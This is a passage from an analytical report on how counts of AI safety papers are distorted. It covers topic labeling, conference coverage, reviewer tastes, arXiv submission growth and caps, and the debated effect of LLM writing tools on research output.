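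Measured shares also depend on how a study counts papers that belong to several topics. If each paper gets one label, the shares add up to 100%, so one topic can gain only if another loses. But if papers can have several labels, every topic's share can rise at once when the average number of labels per paper increases. Overlapping keyword searches, such as those in the arXiv genealogy, have the same effect.

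Silva and Oduro's model could also record a second topic for each paper, but their published totals use only the main one. Totals for the second topic would show how much work on a topic such as evaluations is counted under another topic.

### What conferences, forums and companies leave out

The conferences on a fixed list don't all take place every year. The language-processing conference NAACL wasn't held in 2020 or 2023, but it contributed 695 papers to the ten-conference total for 2025. If 6.4% of those were about safety, the same share as across all ten conferences, leaving NAACL out would lower the 2023–2025 growth in safety papers from 8.0-fold to about 7.7-fold. This effect is small compared with that of the choice of definition.

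Reviewers' tastes could matter more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, so most safety papers are judged by general machine learning reviewers. If reviewers came to like the subject more after ChatGPT, the number of accepted papers would rise even if researchers submitted no more of them. Counting submissions as well as acceptances would separate a change in reviewers' tastes from a change in how much researchers submit. This is possible for ICLR, which makes its rejected submissions public. Peer review also makes conference counts lag behind arXiv counts.

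Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 labs and researchers because the latest safety work often first appears outside peer review. They chose the 35 from earlier surveys, which favours labs and researchers that were already well known. ETO excludes most conceptual work, a separate gap that searching for preprints can't fill.

A change in where researchers publish can also look like growth. If people who used to write forum posts start submitting the same kind of work to conferences, a count of conference papers will rise even though the amount of research hasn't changed.

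Hand-curated lists cover more of this material but contain their own errors. The three invented titles in the 2025 Shallow Review are less than 0.5% of its 772 outputs, too few to affect any topic's share. But nobody has reported checking the whole list, so the overall error rate is unknown.

Research that companies keep private is missing from every count. If a company stops publishing its work on defences, the topic shrinks in the data even if the team doubles in size. Readers therefore can't tell from the counts whether the research changed or the publication policy did.

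### More papers per researcher

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools that make research faster and easier. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month while it works out a longer-term policy.

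Some of the additional papers contain little additional work. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes arXiv's concern about thin papers and "salami papers", which split one project into several submissions. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while arXiv as a whole roughly doubled, so the measured change in safety's share depends on the denominator. If safety papers had quadrupled over the same period, their share of all arXiv papers would have roughly doubled, but their share of the AI category would have fallen by at least a third.

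Researchers disagree about how much AI tools raise an author's output. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used software to detect AI-assisted abstracts and found that arXiv authors posted about 36% more papers after their first such abstract, relative to similar authors who had none. The data end in June 2024 and leave out the core AI subjects, so they don't measure safety research directly.

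Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that this method can show a rise in output even if AI tools have no effect. An author who posts five papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged than an author who posts one. The month before an author's first flagged paper has no flagged papers by definition, so the author tends to have posted few papers that month, and later months look busier by comparison. To test this, Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find". They got an average effect of 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, almost the same as the 0.36 they got with a detector.

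In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but say it is too small to explain their result. They took authors whose abstracts were flagged in 2023 and compared their output in early 2024 with early 2022. It had risen by 17% to 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, but that could include a general rise in submissions over those two years. A more cautious comparison, which included future adopters in the control group, gave about 7%. The team regards this as a lower bound and doesn't claim that any of the estimates proves cause and effect.

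The original 36% therefore looks too high for the models of that period, but newer models may have a larger effect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that, in a sample of mathematics preprints, the share whose authors disclosed substantive AI use rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August.

Even a 36% increase would explain little of the growth in safety papers. Dividing the eightfold rise at conferences by 1.36 still leaves an almost sixfold rise. Conference papers also have to pass peer review, and *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) points out that growth in preprints doesn't show whether the extra manuscripts pass it.

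### When extra papers change shares

If AI tools raise output by the same percentage in every topic, the total number of papers rises but each topic's share stays the same. In an extreme case where they raise output by 36% in a topic with 30% of safety papers and have no effect on other topics, that topic's share would rise to about 37%. That is enough to distort a modest trend in interpretability, but far too little to explain the fall in theory's share from 17.6% to 0.6%.

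Adoption of AI writing tools seems uneven. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found a larger increase in AI-assisted writing among authors who had already done AI research. This could inflate safety's share of all science. It should have less effect on each topic's share of safety research, since most safety authors have that experience, though AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others. An AI agent can run and write up a benchmark with little help, but it can't replace the participants in a human study.

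AI tools may also change what researchers choose to study. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 41 million papers that links AI use with higher output but a narrower range of topics. If safety researchers have also moved towards subjects that suit the tools, the change in topic shares is real, even though the tools caused it.

Repositories' responses to the surge in papers will affect future counts. arXiv's limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time, rather than the amount of science done, now determines how much enters the record each month. A slowdown after October 2026 may therefore partly reflect the limit.

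Other rules affect particular kinds of work. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now accepts review and position papers only after peer review. This will tend to lower counts of conceptual work. Cohen (2026), director of the social science repository SocArXiv, says that for about three months from November 2025 it turned away papers about AI models, tests of those models and theories about the future of AI. A monthly count from SocArXiv would show a gap in these papers that winter, even if researchers were still writing them.

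### What each measure can support

| Measure | A claim it can support | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers on a topic at the same conferences | Researchers published more on the topic there | Larger conferences, reviewers' tastes, delay |
| Share of safety papers | The topic grew faster than the rest of safety, under one definition | Borderline cases, small early totals |
| Share of all accepted papers | The topic gained ground within machine learning | Changes in which conferences take place |
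| Keyword count on arXiv | More papers used the phrase | New vocabulary, thin papers, repository rules |
| Count with several labels per paper | More papers dealt with the subject in some way | More labels per paper |
| Hand-curated list | A range of work existed that year, including blog posts | Search effort, changed categories, wrong entries |

None of these measures the quality of research, and good writing has become a worse guide to that quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but the relationship was reversed among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for more than 7,000 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern. A classifier that reads abstracts has no better way to tell strong work from weak, and the conference projects don't use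 one for that.

Paper counts don't measure effort, because a three-year proof and a three-week benchmark each count as one paper. They also don't measure how much the research reduces risk, which depends on whether a method works and whether developers use it. For example, one paper broke 13 published defences, but under a broad definition the defences count as 13 papers on robustness and the paper that broke them counts as one.
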